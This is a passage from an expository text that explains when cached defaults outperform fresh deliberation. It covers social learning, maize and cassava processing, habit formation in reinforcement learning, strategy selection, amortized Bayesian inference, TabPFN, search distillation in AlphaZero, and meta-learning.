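The first copiers do very well, so copying spreads. But copiers benefit from other people's thinking without adding to it, and as they become more common, more people copy other copiers and fewer notice when conditions change. Copying stops spreading when five in six people copy, because copiers then do no better than those who work things out. Everyone then averages 6, the same as if nobody copied. The population would do better if only half copied, but it can't stay there because anyone still working things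 out would gain by switching to copying.

The paradox holds for people who either always copy or always think. In 2007 Magnus Enquist and two colleagues proposed a third strategy, critical social learning, in which people copy first and think for themselves only if the copied act fails. In a population of only critical learners who always notice a failure, everyone ends up with the best act, and people work it out only after a change, which happens one time in ten. The average payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6.

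Noticing a failure is unlikely to be free. If checking uses up more than 0.6, a person who skips the check and simply copies does better, since among critical learners she is right 90% of the time and averages 9. Pure copying then comes back. Checking is also fallible. Suppose that critical learners notice only half of the failures. About 91% of them then act correctly and the average payoff is 8.7, which is still good. If they notice only one failure in ten, just over half of them act correctly and the average is 5.1, lower than if everybody had worked it out from the start. (The share who act correctly is n / (0.1 + 0.9n), where n is the share of failures they notice.)

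Critical learning works well where mistakes show quickly, as with a boat that leaks, and badly where they don't. Someone who eats badly prepared cassava and still feels well can wrongly conclude that it was prepared properly.

### Maize without lime, cassava without time

Someone who knows only the steps of a procedure can't tell which to keep when circumstances change. Genetically inherited defaults also go wrong in changed surroundings, but people can carry a procedure across an ocean in a single voyage and lose a step on the way.

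The peoples of Mexico and Central America, who domesticated maize, traditionally cook it in water with lime or wood ash. The alkali visibly loosens the skins, makes the grain easier to grind and helps the dough hold together. It also releases niacin, a vitamin that the human gut can hardly absorb from untreated maize, but cooks can't see this happen. When Europeans took maize home, they left out the lime. They had mills to grind the grain, so the step seemed unnecessary judging by its visible benefits.

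Poor people who lived almost entirely on maize developed pellagra, which causes a rash, diarrhoea and dementia, and often kills, while people who also ate enough meat, milk or beans came to no harm. A Spanish physician described the disease in the 1730s, and it later became common in northern Italy. It broke out across the American South in the early twentieth century, with about three million cases and 100,000 deaths by 1940. Doctors suspected an infection or spoiled grain until Joseph Goldberger, a public health service physician, showed in the 1910s and 1920s that the cause was diet. Chemists identified the missing vitamin only in 1937, some two centuries after the first description. Individual eaters had no realistic way to check the procedure, and for most of that time neither did the experts.

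Cassava poisoning more often comes from rushed processing. Portuguese traders brought the plant from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century, and African farmers developed their own ways of processing it, often soaking the roots for several days and drying them in the sun. Drought, war and demand from city markets have all led families to soak the roots for fewer days. If they also eat little protein, which supplies the sulphur the body needs to break down the cyanide left in the roots, some of them develop konzo. Their legs become stiff and paralysed, usually within days, and never fully recover. During a drought in 1981, more than a thousand people fell ill in one province of northern Mozambique, most of them women and children.

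The families had good reasons to hurry, and a procedure can be shortened safely, but doing so takes some knowledge of what its steps do. Chemists who knew that soaking gives the enzyme time to work have since devised a quicter way to treat cassava flour. The cook mixes the flour with water, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it in the shade for about five hours. The enzyme breaks down most of the remaining linamarin, and the cyanide escapes into the air before the flour is cooked.

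## How individual learning turns past deliberation into habits and rules of thumb

People also work out procedures for themselves. A driver who has just moved house plans the route to work on the first morning, and a month later drives it without planning. The same person makes the early effort and benefits from it later. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes such shortcuts as fast pattern recognition that approximates what slower deliberation would have concluded.

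### Stored values instead of planning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents can learn from rewards which actions to take. Researchers distinguish two ways of choosing. A model-based agent knows what each action leads to, and plans by working through the possible sequences of actions and picking the best. A model-free agent stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest estimate. It keeps no record of what that reward consists of.

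The agent corrects a stored value each time it takes the action. In a common version, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that comes next, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action there, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive if things turned out better than the stored value implied.

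In this invented example, a rat in a maze can turn left into a room with one door, which hides cheese worth 10, or right into a room with one door, which hides seeds worth 6. It already values turning right at 6, and its learning rate is 0.5. An experimenter sends it left a few times. The second and third columns of the table show how it learns about the cheese:

| Trip to the left | Learning: opening the door | Learning: turning left | Cheese now worthless: opening the door | Cheese now worthless: turning left |
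|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.9 | | |

On the first trip, the rat learns only that the door is good. On the second, it enters a room it already values, and some of that value passes back to the turn that led there. By the fourth trip, turning left looks better than turning right, and after many more, the values of the door and the left turn both approach 10. The rat can then choose correctly at the entrance by comparing the values of the two turns.

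Stored values save more computation on longer routes. In a maze with 20 two-way turns in a row, a planner who checks every route has to evaluate 2^20 of them, or about a million. A rat with accurate stored values makes only 20 comparisons, one at each turn.

### A habit that outlives its reason

Suppose the rat later falls ill after eating cheese somewhere else, so cheese is now worth 0 to it. A rat that plans knows that the left turn leads to cheese and immediately turns right. The model-free rat still has a value of 10 stored for turning left. As the last two columns of the table show, the first disappointing trip doesn't change that value, which takes three trips to fall below 6.

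Psychologists use this difference to test whether an animal is acting out of habit. In the outcome-devaluation test, they train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they give the rats pellets followed by an injection that makes them ill, until the rats refuse the pellets. Then they return the rats to the lever with the dispenser switched off, and compare how often they press with how often rats that never came to dislike the pellets do. The dispenser is off because a model-free rat that tasted a disgusting pellet after each press would soon learn to stop. Without pellets, only a rat that connects the lever with the food has a reason to press less than the comparison group.

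Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed it less once they disliked the food, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The evidence for people is less clear. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found a similar effect of practice in people working for snacks, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extended training.

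A habit of this kind can still be a good default. In the maze, the model-free rat loses 6 units on each of three trips, or 18 in total, every time the cheese becomes worthless. If planning uses one unit more than the habit on every trip, the habit is better as long as such changes are more than 18 trips apart. (How an animal settles whether habit or planning controls a decision is a separate question.)

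### Learning which way of thinking to use

A stored value doesn't help in a situation the agent has never encountered, and storing a separate answer for every situation takes too much memory. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses the Rubik's cube as an example. A computer with a gigantic look-up table can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest people need about 50, but they only have to memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and learn when to use each.

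Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose an account of how people learn when to use which strategy. From features of the problem, such as its length, a person predicts how good each strategy's result will be and how long it will take. The person then uses the strategy with the highest value of computation, which in this model is

expected reward − (value of a unit of time × expected time).

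Suppose a correct answer to a quiz question earns 10 cents. Careful reasoning is right 95% of the time and takes 20 seconds, and a quick guess is right 70% of the time and takes two. If the person could otherwise earn 0.1 cents per second, careful reasoning is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 cents after subtracting the earnings given up, and guessing is worth 7 − 0.2 = 6.8 cents. If the person could earn 0.2 cents per second, the values are 5.5 and 6.6 cents, so guessing is better.

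Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights change after every use of a strategy. The model estimates the value of time from the person's recent rate of earning. It draws the weights at random from the range that still seems plausible, so a strategy the person knows little about gets an occasional trial. Without these trials, a person who always used the strategy that currently looked best might never find out that another was better.

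In their first experiment, 100 participants learned two ways of sorting numbers. Cocktail sort moves back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort builds short sorted lists and combines them. A comparison took people about 0.2 seconds in cocktail sort and 1.1 seconds in merge sort, but cocktail sort needs far more comparisons if a long list is nearly in reverse order. After practising on 11 lists, participants chose a method for new ones. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster, and for 30% of the long, nearly sorted lists, where it was slower. Earlier models that only learn which strategy works best on average did not reproduce this pattern.

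Two further experiments tested whether people learn how much to think. In one, participants had four minutes per round to choose among gambles, on problems where examining the possible payoffs wasted time. The share of problems in which they examined any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned points faster. Boredom could also explain this, so Lieder and Griffiths tested the opposite case, in which gambles that had not been worth studying became the only way to win anything. Participants then examined 6.4 payoffs per gamble of this type instead of 5.0, and made better choices.

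A fourth experiment mixed problems that called for different strategies. Participants acted as bankers who compared two companies on several ratings of known reliability. Half of the problems required following only the most reliable rating, and the other half required weighing all of them. Anyone who always used one of these strategies would have been right half the time. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time in the first ten trials and 80% in the last ten. Lieder and Griffiths concede that a single strategy that works on both types of problem could also explain this.

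A simpler model, which learns only how well each strategy does on average, fitted data from an earlier experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto better than theirs did. People in that experiment made 168 investment choices in an environment where one strategy was right throughout. The simpler model scored 60.7 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, and the model with features scored 68.9 (lower is better). We would expect this if features help only when problems differ, because in that experiment there was nothing for the features to predict. But the result doesn't show how often people bother to use features in ordinary life.

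### How counting becomes remembering

Children learning arithmetic turn deliberation into stored answers. A child who adds 3 and 4 on her fingers may count out three, count out four, and then count all seven, which makes 14 counts. A better method is to start at four and count up three more. Eventually she remembers that the answer is seven.

Lieder and Griffiths simulated this development. Following earlier work, they assumed that each count takes half a second and goes wrong 4% of the time. The long method then takes seven seconds and is free of miscounts 56% of the time, while counting up from four takes 1.5 seconds and is free of them 88% of the time. Each answer the simulated child reaches strengthens the memory link between the problem and that answer, by 0.06 if it is right and 0.03 if it is wrong. Over many problems, the long method became common and then gave way to counting up from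 the larger number, and remembering the answer finally replaced both, much as in real children.

Wrong answers are remembered too, so memory is least reliable for problems the child used to get wrong. The simulated children learned to allow for this and relied on memory more for easy problems than for hard ones. They needed more than 1,000 examples to extend the better counting method to every problem. Problems such as 4 + 25 sped this up, presumably because counting out 25 on one's fingers makes the difference between the methods obvious.

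### Thoughts as actions

An agent can also choose its thoughts one at a time instead of picking a whole strategy. Researchers describe this choice by adapting the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In the metalevel version, the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus one action that stops the thinking and carries out whatever now looks best. Each computation has a small negative reward, and the agent receives the reward for acting only when it stops thinking.

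In an example from *Learning to select computations*, an agent predicts whether a share price will rise. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Each computation gives one piece of evidence for a rise or a fall, and the agent may do up to 29. At first, both outcomes seem equally likely, so a prediction has an expected value of 0. After one piece of evidence for a rise, the agent's probability of a rise is 2/3, so predicting a rise has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

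One more computation by itself has no value. If the new evidence agrees with the old, the agent predicts a rise, as it would have done anyway. If it disagrees, the agent is back at even odds. Averaged over these cases, the prediction is still worth 0.33. Two more computations raise the expected value to 0.40, because together they can change the agent's prediction. They are worth doing if each one lowers the agent's payoff by less than about 0.033. An agent that always assumes its next computation will be the last would stop too early in that case.

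Working out the best policy means evaluating every state of belief in this way, which soon takes too long. *Learning to select computations* introduces Bayesian metalevel policy search, which estimates the value of each computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. One is the benefit of doing that computation and then stopping, which is 0 in the example. Another is the benefit of knowing everything that thinking could reveal, in this case exactly how likely a rise is, which is 0.17. The true benefit lies between the two, so the method takes a weighted average and subtracts a multiple of the penalty for computing. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a penalty of 0.01, for instance, the estimate is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and the agent correctly goes on thinking. For problems with several unknowns, a third quantity is the benefit of knowing everything relevant to one particular computation.

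The program searches for good weights offline. It tries a set on thousands of practice problems, uses the results to pick a more promising set, and repeats. When it makes a decision, it only has to calculate the three quantities for each possible computation and do the best one, or stop if none has a positive value.

| Problem | Learned policy | Best possible policy | Stopping as if the next computation were the last |
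|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among two to five options | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.60 |
| Planning a short route (two or three steps) | 0.367 | 0.373 | not reported separately |

The learned policy reached 99.1% and 98.4% of the best possible performance. This comparison wasn't possible for longer routes, because calculating the best policy would have taken more than six hours. When choosing among options, an approximation from Hay and Russell's group did very slightly better than the learned policy, at 0.656, but it does not apply directly to planning.

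The method's designers also counted the time the learned policy takes to run. In an invented emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and one computer for weather simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. The policy took about one millisecond to choose the next simulation with 10 cities and three with 30. Even if it had taken 3.6 seconds, the manager would have lost at most one simulation. The policy led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. This advantage would shrink if each simulation took only a few milliseconds. The time needed to calculate one of the three quantities exactly also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

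People seem to learn how much to plan by trial and error. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, had 193 people guide a spider through 35 mazes. Participants could click on a location to see its reward before moving, but they lost points for each click. Where rewards varied widely, they clicked more as the experiment went on, averaging about 5.6 clicks per maze whether a click took away one point or five. Where rewards hardly varied, they clicked less over time, averaging 2.6 clicks per maze when a click took away one point and 0.6 when it took away five.

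The researchers then asked which learning rule best described each person. One candidate learns what each click is worth, as the rat learns what a turn is worth. Another strengthens whatever tendencies led to good scores, without estimating values. The second rule described 137 of the 193 people better. If that is right, people can learn when to stop thinking without estimating what each thought is worth.

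### Reusing earlier inferences

Someone who has just worked out one probability can reuse part of the work for a related question. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out a consequence: if two answers share a computation, they will be correlated, and an error in it will affect both. It reports that Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, found some evidence of such correlations in people. (Amortized inference is the term for spreading the cost of one computation over many later questions.)

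In three later experiments, people answered two questions in a row about a natural scene. The way the first question was put together influenced answers to the second, but only if the questions were related. If the first question had only tired people or changed their mood, it should have affected answers to unrelated questions too. Results from participants whose attention was divided suggested that people keep a summary of the earlier inference rather than all its details.

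In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that people learn a general shortcut from questions to answers. The shortcut has limited capacity, so it is most accurate for the kinds of question a person meets often. This could explain why people give too little weight to the prior probability in some studies, an error called base-rate neglect, and too little weight to the evidence in others.

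Suppose a doctor has learned from cases in which the probability of disease before testing was always 50%. Only the test results varied, so she learned to go by the test. When a result was twice as common in people with the disease, she correctly estimated a 67% chance of disease. She still says 67% when the prior probability is 10%, although the right answer is 18%. A colleague who has seen only nearly uninformative tests has learned to go by the prior, which was accurate for those cases. If the prior is 10% and a result is 20 times as common in people with the disease, he stays near 10%, although the right answer is 69%.

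These numbers are invented, but Dasgupta and colleagues report an experiment in which changing the mix of questions produced each error. This is better evidence for a learned shortcut than either error alone, since a fixed flaw in human reasoning should not reverse direction with recent experience.

### What the learner starts with

Lieder and Griffiths argue that the mind avoids the deliberation regress by learning the value of a strategy instead of computing it. This seems right at the moment of decision, because predicting that value from a few features is quick. But a learner needs several things before it can learn.

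The model of strategy selection chooses among strategies that the researchers supplied and cannot invent new ones. In the arithmetic simulation, they added the method of counting up from the larger number after 95 problems, because real children took about that long to discover it.

A learner also needs to notice the right features. The sorting model started with the length of a list and a measure of how sorted it was, and the models of the spider game had 52 features. If a learner can't perceive the feature that separates two types of problem, it will learn from practice a single compromise strategy for both. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a neural network could also learn the features.

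The learning rule itself can be badly tuned. In one of the four versions of the spider game, people who learned to plan more when they should have planned less had an average learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those who adapted well. He and colleagues suspect that the fast learners kept overshooting. Lieder and Griffiths consider that people may also have a simpler way of selecting strategies than the one in their model. Something would then have to select between the two, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide.

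Griffiths suggests that evolution has done the equivalent of "pre-training" on far more data than any individual will see. Even a hundred-year life contains fewer than 900,000 hours of experience, and much of it comes too late to be useful.

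## Amortized inference: paying for computation during training

Researchers can give a neural network far more practice than a person gets in a lifetime, because a computer can generate the practice cases. In Bayesian inference, they train a network on simulated problems, and it can then answer real ones almost immediately.

### Working out one case at a time

Suppose a psychologist has recorded how a volunteer answered 500 quick questions and how long each answer took. Her theory is that people accumulate noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. She wants to know how fast this volunteer accumulates evidence and how high the threshold is. These unknowns are the parameters, θ, and the recordings are the data, x. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, p(θ | x), which is the probability of each combination of parameter values given the data. The posterior equals the prior, p(θ), times the likelihood,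 p(x | θ), divided by p(x).

The difficult term is p(x), which averages p(x | θ) over every possible combination of parameter values. If she tries 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Statisticians usually avoid this sum with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves between combinations, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC still has to evaluate p(x | θ) at each of thousands of steps, and start again for the next volunteer.

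### The amortized algorithm

Amortized inference moves most of this work to a time before any real data arrive:

1. Draw a set of parameters θ from the prior.
2. Simulate the theory with those parameters to produce a made-up data set x.
3. Give x to a neural network, which returns a probability distribution over parameters, q(θ | x).
4. Calculate the loss, −log q(θ | x), at the parameters that actually produced x. Gradient descent then adjusts the network slightly to lower it.
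5. Repeat with many thousands or millions of simulated data sets.
6. Give the trained network the real data, and it returns its estimate of the posterior.

*Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) divides amortized inference into a training phase and an inference phase, which correspond to the offline and online computation for a default. The method needs only a simulation, so it also works for theories whose likelihood, p(x | θ), nobody can write down. Training doesn't require computing correct posteriors for the network to copy.

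The network nevertheless approaches the correct posterior because of how the average loss breaks down. Simulation produces each pair of θ and x with probability p(x) · p(θ | x), so the average loss is

Σ_x p(x) Σ_θ p(θ | x) · [−log q(θ | x)]

Adding and subtracting log p(θ | x) inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

Σ_x p(x) · KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)) + Σ_x p(x) · H(p(θ | x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_θ p · log(p/q), which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. H is the uncertainty left in the true posterior. Training can't change H, because H doesn't depend on q. Lowering the average loss therefore means lowering the average divergence of q from the true posterior, weighted by p(x), how often training produces each data set.

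Because the average loss weights each divergence by how often the result occurs, a large error on a rare result barely raises it. In the earlier example of a disease that 10% of patients have, the right answer after a positive test was 18%. If the network answers 30%, the divergence is 0.037. If the test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it, 44% of results are positive, and the error raises the average loss by 0.016. Suppose also that one test in a million is smudged and gives no information, so the right answer is still 10%, but the network answers 99%. That divergence is 3.8, about a hundred times larger, yet it raises the average loss by only 0.0000038. Correcting the 99% answer therefore lowers the loss about 4,000 times less than correcting the 30% answer.

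If training never produces a smudged test, its weight is zero and the network's answer to it doesn't affect the loss. The derivation therefore gives no guarantee about data that training rarely or never produces. A network may still do well on such data, since it tends to give similar answers to similar inputs, but that has to be checked. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024), Li, Vehtari and colleagues run diagnostics on each data set and use MCMC where the network's answer isn't good enough.

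### The amortization gap

A network can also do worse than case-by-case computation on familiar data, because the same finite set of connections must produce the answer to every case. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured this shortfall in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder learns to generate images from a short list of hidden numbers, and a second network, the encoder, estimates the hidden numbers behind a given image. The encoder's training uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q ‖ p), but the comparison with case-by-case computation is the same.

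Let q be the encoder's answer for one image, and let q* be the best answer of the same mathematical form, found by optimizing for that image alone. Then

approximation gap = KL(q* ‖ p)

amortization gap = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)

The approximation gap arises because the permitted form, such as a set of independent bell curves, can't match the true posterior exactly. The amortization gap is the further loss from using one network for all images instead of optimizing for each. Cremer and colleagues found these average gaps with independent bell curves, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits):

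| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The measurements used images from the training set, so unfamiliar images can't explain the amortization gap. A more flexible form of answer reduced the approximation gap on photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap was then 42.12. The photograph figures come from only 100 images, because optimizing for each image separately took so much computation. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing.

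The default in the invented break-even example at the start picked acts worth 2 units less than the best. The amortization gap is a measured loss of this kind. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests the compromise of starting from the network's answer and improving it with some further optimization on the case at hand.

### How many data sets recover the training time

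*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) recommends a break-even calculation like the one for defaults, to find how many data sets it takes before an amortized method overtakes a case-by-case one. Two comparisons with Stan, a widely used program for MCMC, contain the necessary figures. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) deals with data that fall into groups, such as pupils in schools, and *From Mice to Trains* (2026) with data about networks of links. The last row follows by arithmetic:

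| | Grouped data | Networks of links |
|---|---|---|
| Training the neural network | 12 hours | 38.85 minutes |
| Neural network, per data set | 4 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Stan, per data set | 35 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Data sets needed to recover the training time | 21 | about 590 |

The first network takes far longer to train but makes up for its training time much sooner, because the alternative is so slow. In the second comparison, Stan finished all 500 data sets in 33 minutes, before the neural network would have finished training. That network was trained on 480,000 simulated data sets, almost a thousand for each one in the test.

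Neither calculation includes the researchers' own time. The count also starts again if the theory changes. If the psychologist decides after ten volunteers that the threshold falls as people grow impatient, she needs new simulations and a new network.

### Training once for many theories

Meta-amortization trains one network for a range of theories. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) does this for three families of models in which people accumulate evidence before deciding. Within each family, a researcher can choose which parameters to estimate and which experimental conditions affect them, and these choices give about 14.6 billion possible models. For each training example, the simulator draws a model at random, then its parameters, then the data. The network receives the data and a description of the model.

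Training the shared network took 24.5 hours on a single graphics processor. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a separate network for every model would take 2.5 hours each, or 36.5 billion hours in total. The shared network therefore takes less time for a researcher who wants to try ten or more models.

Training one network for many models somewhat widens the amortization gap. On benchmark models, the network's typical error in the estimated parameters was 9% to 17% higher than that of networks trained for one model with a matched amount of computation, although these differences were about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Its 192 million simulated training data sets can have covered at most 1.3% of the possible models, yet it gave accurate answers on 1,000 models drawn at random, because the models are combinations of parts that appeared many times in training. On a fourth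 family with a different structure, it was miscalibrated until the researchers trained it further.

### TabPFN and the choice of practice worlds

Prior-fitted networks apply the same idea to prediction. Suppose a hospital has a table with a row for each patient, columns for age and test results, and a last column recording who had complications, which is blank for new patients. The usual approach fits a new model to each table, often after hours of tuning. A prior-fitted network reads the whole table and fills in the blanks without further training.

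Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained such a network, TabPFN, on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make a table, their program draws a random causal graph, in which some variables determine others through randomly chosen functions plus noise. It runs random numbers through the graph, picks some variables as columns, and hides some values of one of them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the hidden value. By the same derivation as before, with the hidden value y in place of the parameters, the loss is lowest when the network returns

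p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the set of complete rows, x is the rest of the row with the blank, and θ is a possible mechanism behind the table. This is the average of the predictions of all possible mechanisms, weighted by how probable the complete rows make each one.

Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight graphics processors. It then did better on classification in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. If an hour of tuning counts the same as an hour on one graphics processor, a rough assumption, the tuning saved on about 670 tables equals the computation used in training. Few laboratories have that many tables, but anyone can download a copy of TabPFN, and users have downloaded the software more than three million times, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026).

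Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN, released this successor in May 2026. It handles up to a million rows, up from 10,000 in the 2025 version. Prior Labs reports that the model came first on TabArena, a public set of 51 prediction problems, without tuning. However, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no such advantage on medical problems.

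Designers of these networks still have to choose the practice tables. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls this choice, the prior, the central modelling assumption of a prior-fitted network. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that TabPFN's uncertainty about its predictions is closely tied to the prior. An earlier version of TabPFN did badly on rapidly oscillating patterns, so Prior Labs added better oscillating functions to the program that generates the tables. It also added tables whose hidden values lie outside the range of the complete rows, so that the network practises extrapolating. These additions prepare the network for more kinds of data, but the designers have to think of each kind, or something similar, in advance.

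TabPFN-3 has a commercial version with a "Thinking" mode, which uses more computation when making predictions. Against a combination of models tuned for four hours, ordinary TabPFN-3 won 56% of comparisons and the Thinking version 69%, in less than a tenth of the combination's running time. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that more computation at prediction time can improve results even after very extensive training.

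### Training a network on its own search

A board-game program can deliberate by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines this search with a neural network that proposes moves. The search explores what follows from the proposals and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, which amortizes the search over the positions that come up when the program plays itself. With a better network, the same amount of search finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

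In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far this training can replace search. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. On a 9-by-9 board, he let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. For the same strength of play, ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one position searched per move.

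To see what this rate implies, take a program that uses 1,000 units of computation in training and 1 unit per move. Two others play equally well, one with ten times as much training and one with a hundred times as much. These are the total units each uses, including training:

| Training | Per move | Total for 1,000 moves | Total for 100,000 moves | Total for 10 million moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
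| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 101,000 | 10,001,000 |
| 10,000 | 1/15 | 10,067 | 16,667 | 676,667 |
| 100,000 | 1/225 | 100,004 | 100,444 | 144,444 |

Each program uses the least total computation for one of the three numbers of moves. So to decide how long to train a program, the designer has to forecast how often people will use it.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, and was surprised that training could so easily replace it. His explanation is that search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve the whole range of decisions. A unit of training therefore improves any single move much less, and is worthwhile only over many moves. Jones studied one game on small boards, and he cautioned that other games might behave differently.

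### The exchange rate for language models

Language models can also use more computation when answering, by writing out their reasoning first or making several attempts. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 hypothesis that doubling the computation used in training makes up for halving the computation used when answering. More recent measurements suggest that this tradeoff depends heavily on the task and on how the model uses the extra computation.

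Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how to train a model that will make several attempts at each question. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (here, the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Making k attempts takes about 2Nk operations per token. A common rule, which considers only training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. They compared models with equal budgets for training and for use. In a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the results were as follows (the middle columns follow from the budgets):

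| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Attempts | Questions with at least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | about 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |
| 455 million | about 21 | 2 | 27.3% |

The smaller model with more training did better on all eight tasks. But these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the smaller model solved about 1% of questions or fewer.

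A model's average accuracy per attempt doesn't determine how much extra attempts help. If a model has a 10% chance on every question, 27 attempts give at least one correct answer 94% of the time, but if it always gets the same tenth of the questions right and always fails the rest, 27 attempts still solve only 10%. The test also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so a user would need some way to recognize the correct one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a grader picks the best attempt. In this analysis, extra attempts use computation better than extra training does if the grader is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

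Written reasoning has mixed results too. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning with models trained to answer directly. The reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times as long. On general multiple-choice questions, a direct model with 7 billion parameters was about as accurate as a reasoning model with 3 billion, with a fifth of the training computation. On open-ended tasks, however, reasoning models were sometimes the best available for a given amount of inference computation, and otherwise close to it. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning before translating worsened the quality score by just over one percentage point.

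*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compares a model that passes its input through some of its layers twice, which adds a quarter more layer computation per token, with a twin that doesn't repeat any layers. It measures how many training tokens the twin needs to match the looped model. When the looped model had trained on 150 million tokens, the twin needed only 0.90 times as many, so the loop was a disadvantage. At 5 billion tokens, the twin needed 1.18 times as many. This is close to the ratio at which the loop makes up for its extra computation in training, which is between 1.16 and 1.25 depending on how one counts. But the twin trains on the additional 18% only once, while the looped model repeats its layers for every token it produces for users.

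## Meta-learning: training a system that learns

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a morsel of food. The food stayed under the same object for a set number of trials, while the objects changed sides at random, before Harlow brought out a new pair. After long practice with many pairs, the monkeys had learned how to learn this kind of task. They guessed on the first trial with each new pair and picked the right object nearly every time after that.

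Meta-learning uses two training loops to produce such an ability. An inner loop learns a single task, such as which of two objects hides the food. An outer loop runs across many tasks and improves how the inner loop learns. Some methods use the outer loop only to tune one setting of an ordinary learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, but the most ambitious ones train an entire learning algorithm from scratch.

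These usually rely on a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers that it updates with each new input. The outer loop gives the network a default way of learning by changing its weights (the strengths of its connections) a little at a time over thousands of tasks. Within a task, only the memory changes. After training, researchers can freeze the weights for good, and the network still gets better at each new task as its memory takes in information about it.

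### Learning to play two slot machines

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method for reinforcement learning at about the same time. Both groups tested it on bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines that each pay out with a fixed probability the player doesn't know. The player must divide a limited number of pulls between exploring, to find out which machines pay out more often, and exploiting the one that looks best so far.

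Wang and colleagues trained a network on two machines like this:

1. Draw a payout probability for each machine at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Reset the network's memory to its starting state.
2. Give the network its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the current pull. It updates its memory and returns a probability of pulling each machine.
3. Pick a machine according to those probabilities. It pays either 1 or nothing.
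4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has made 100 pulls.
5. Adjust the weights slightly, so that pulls that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
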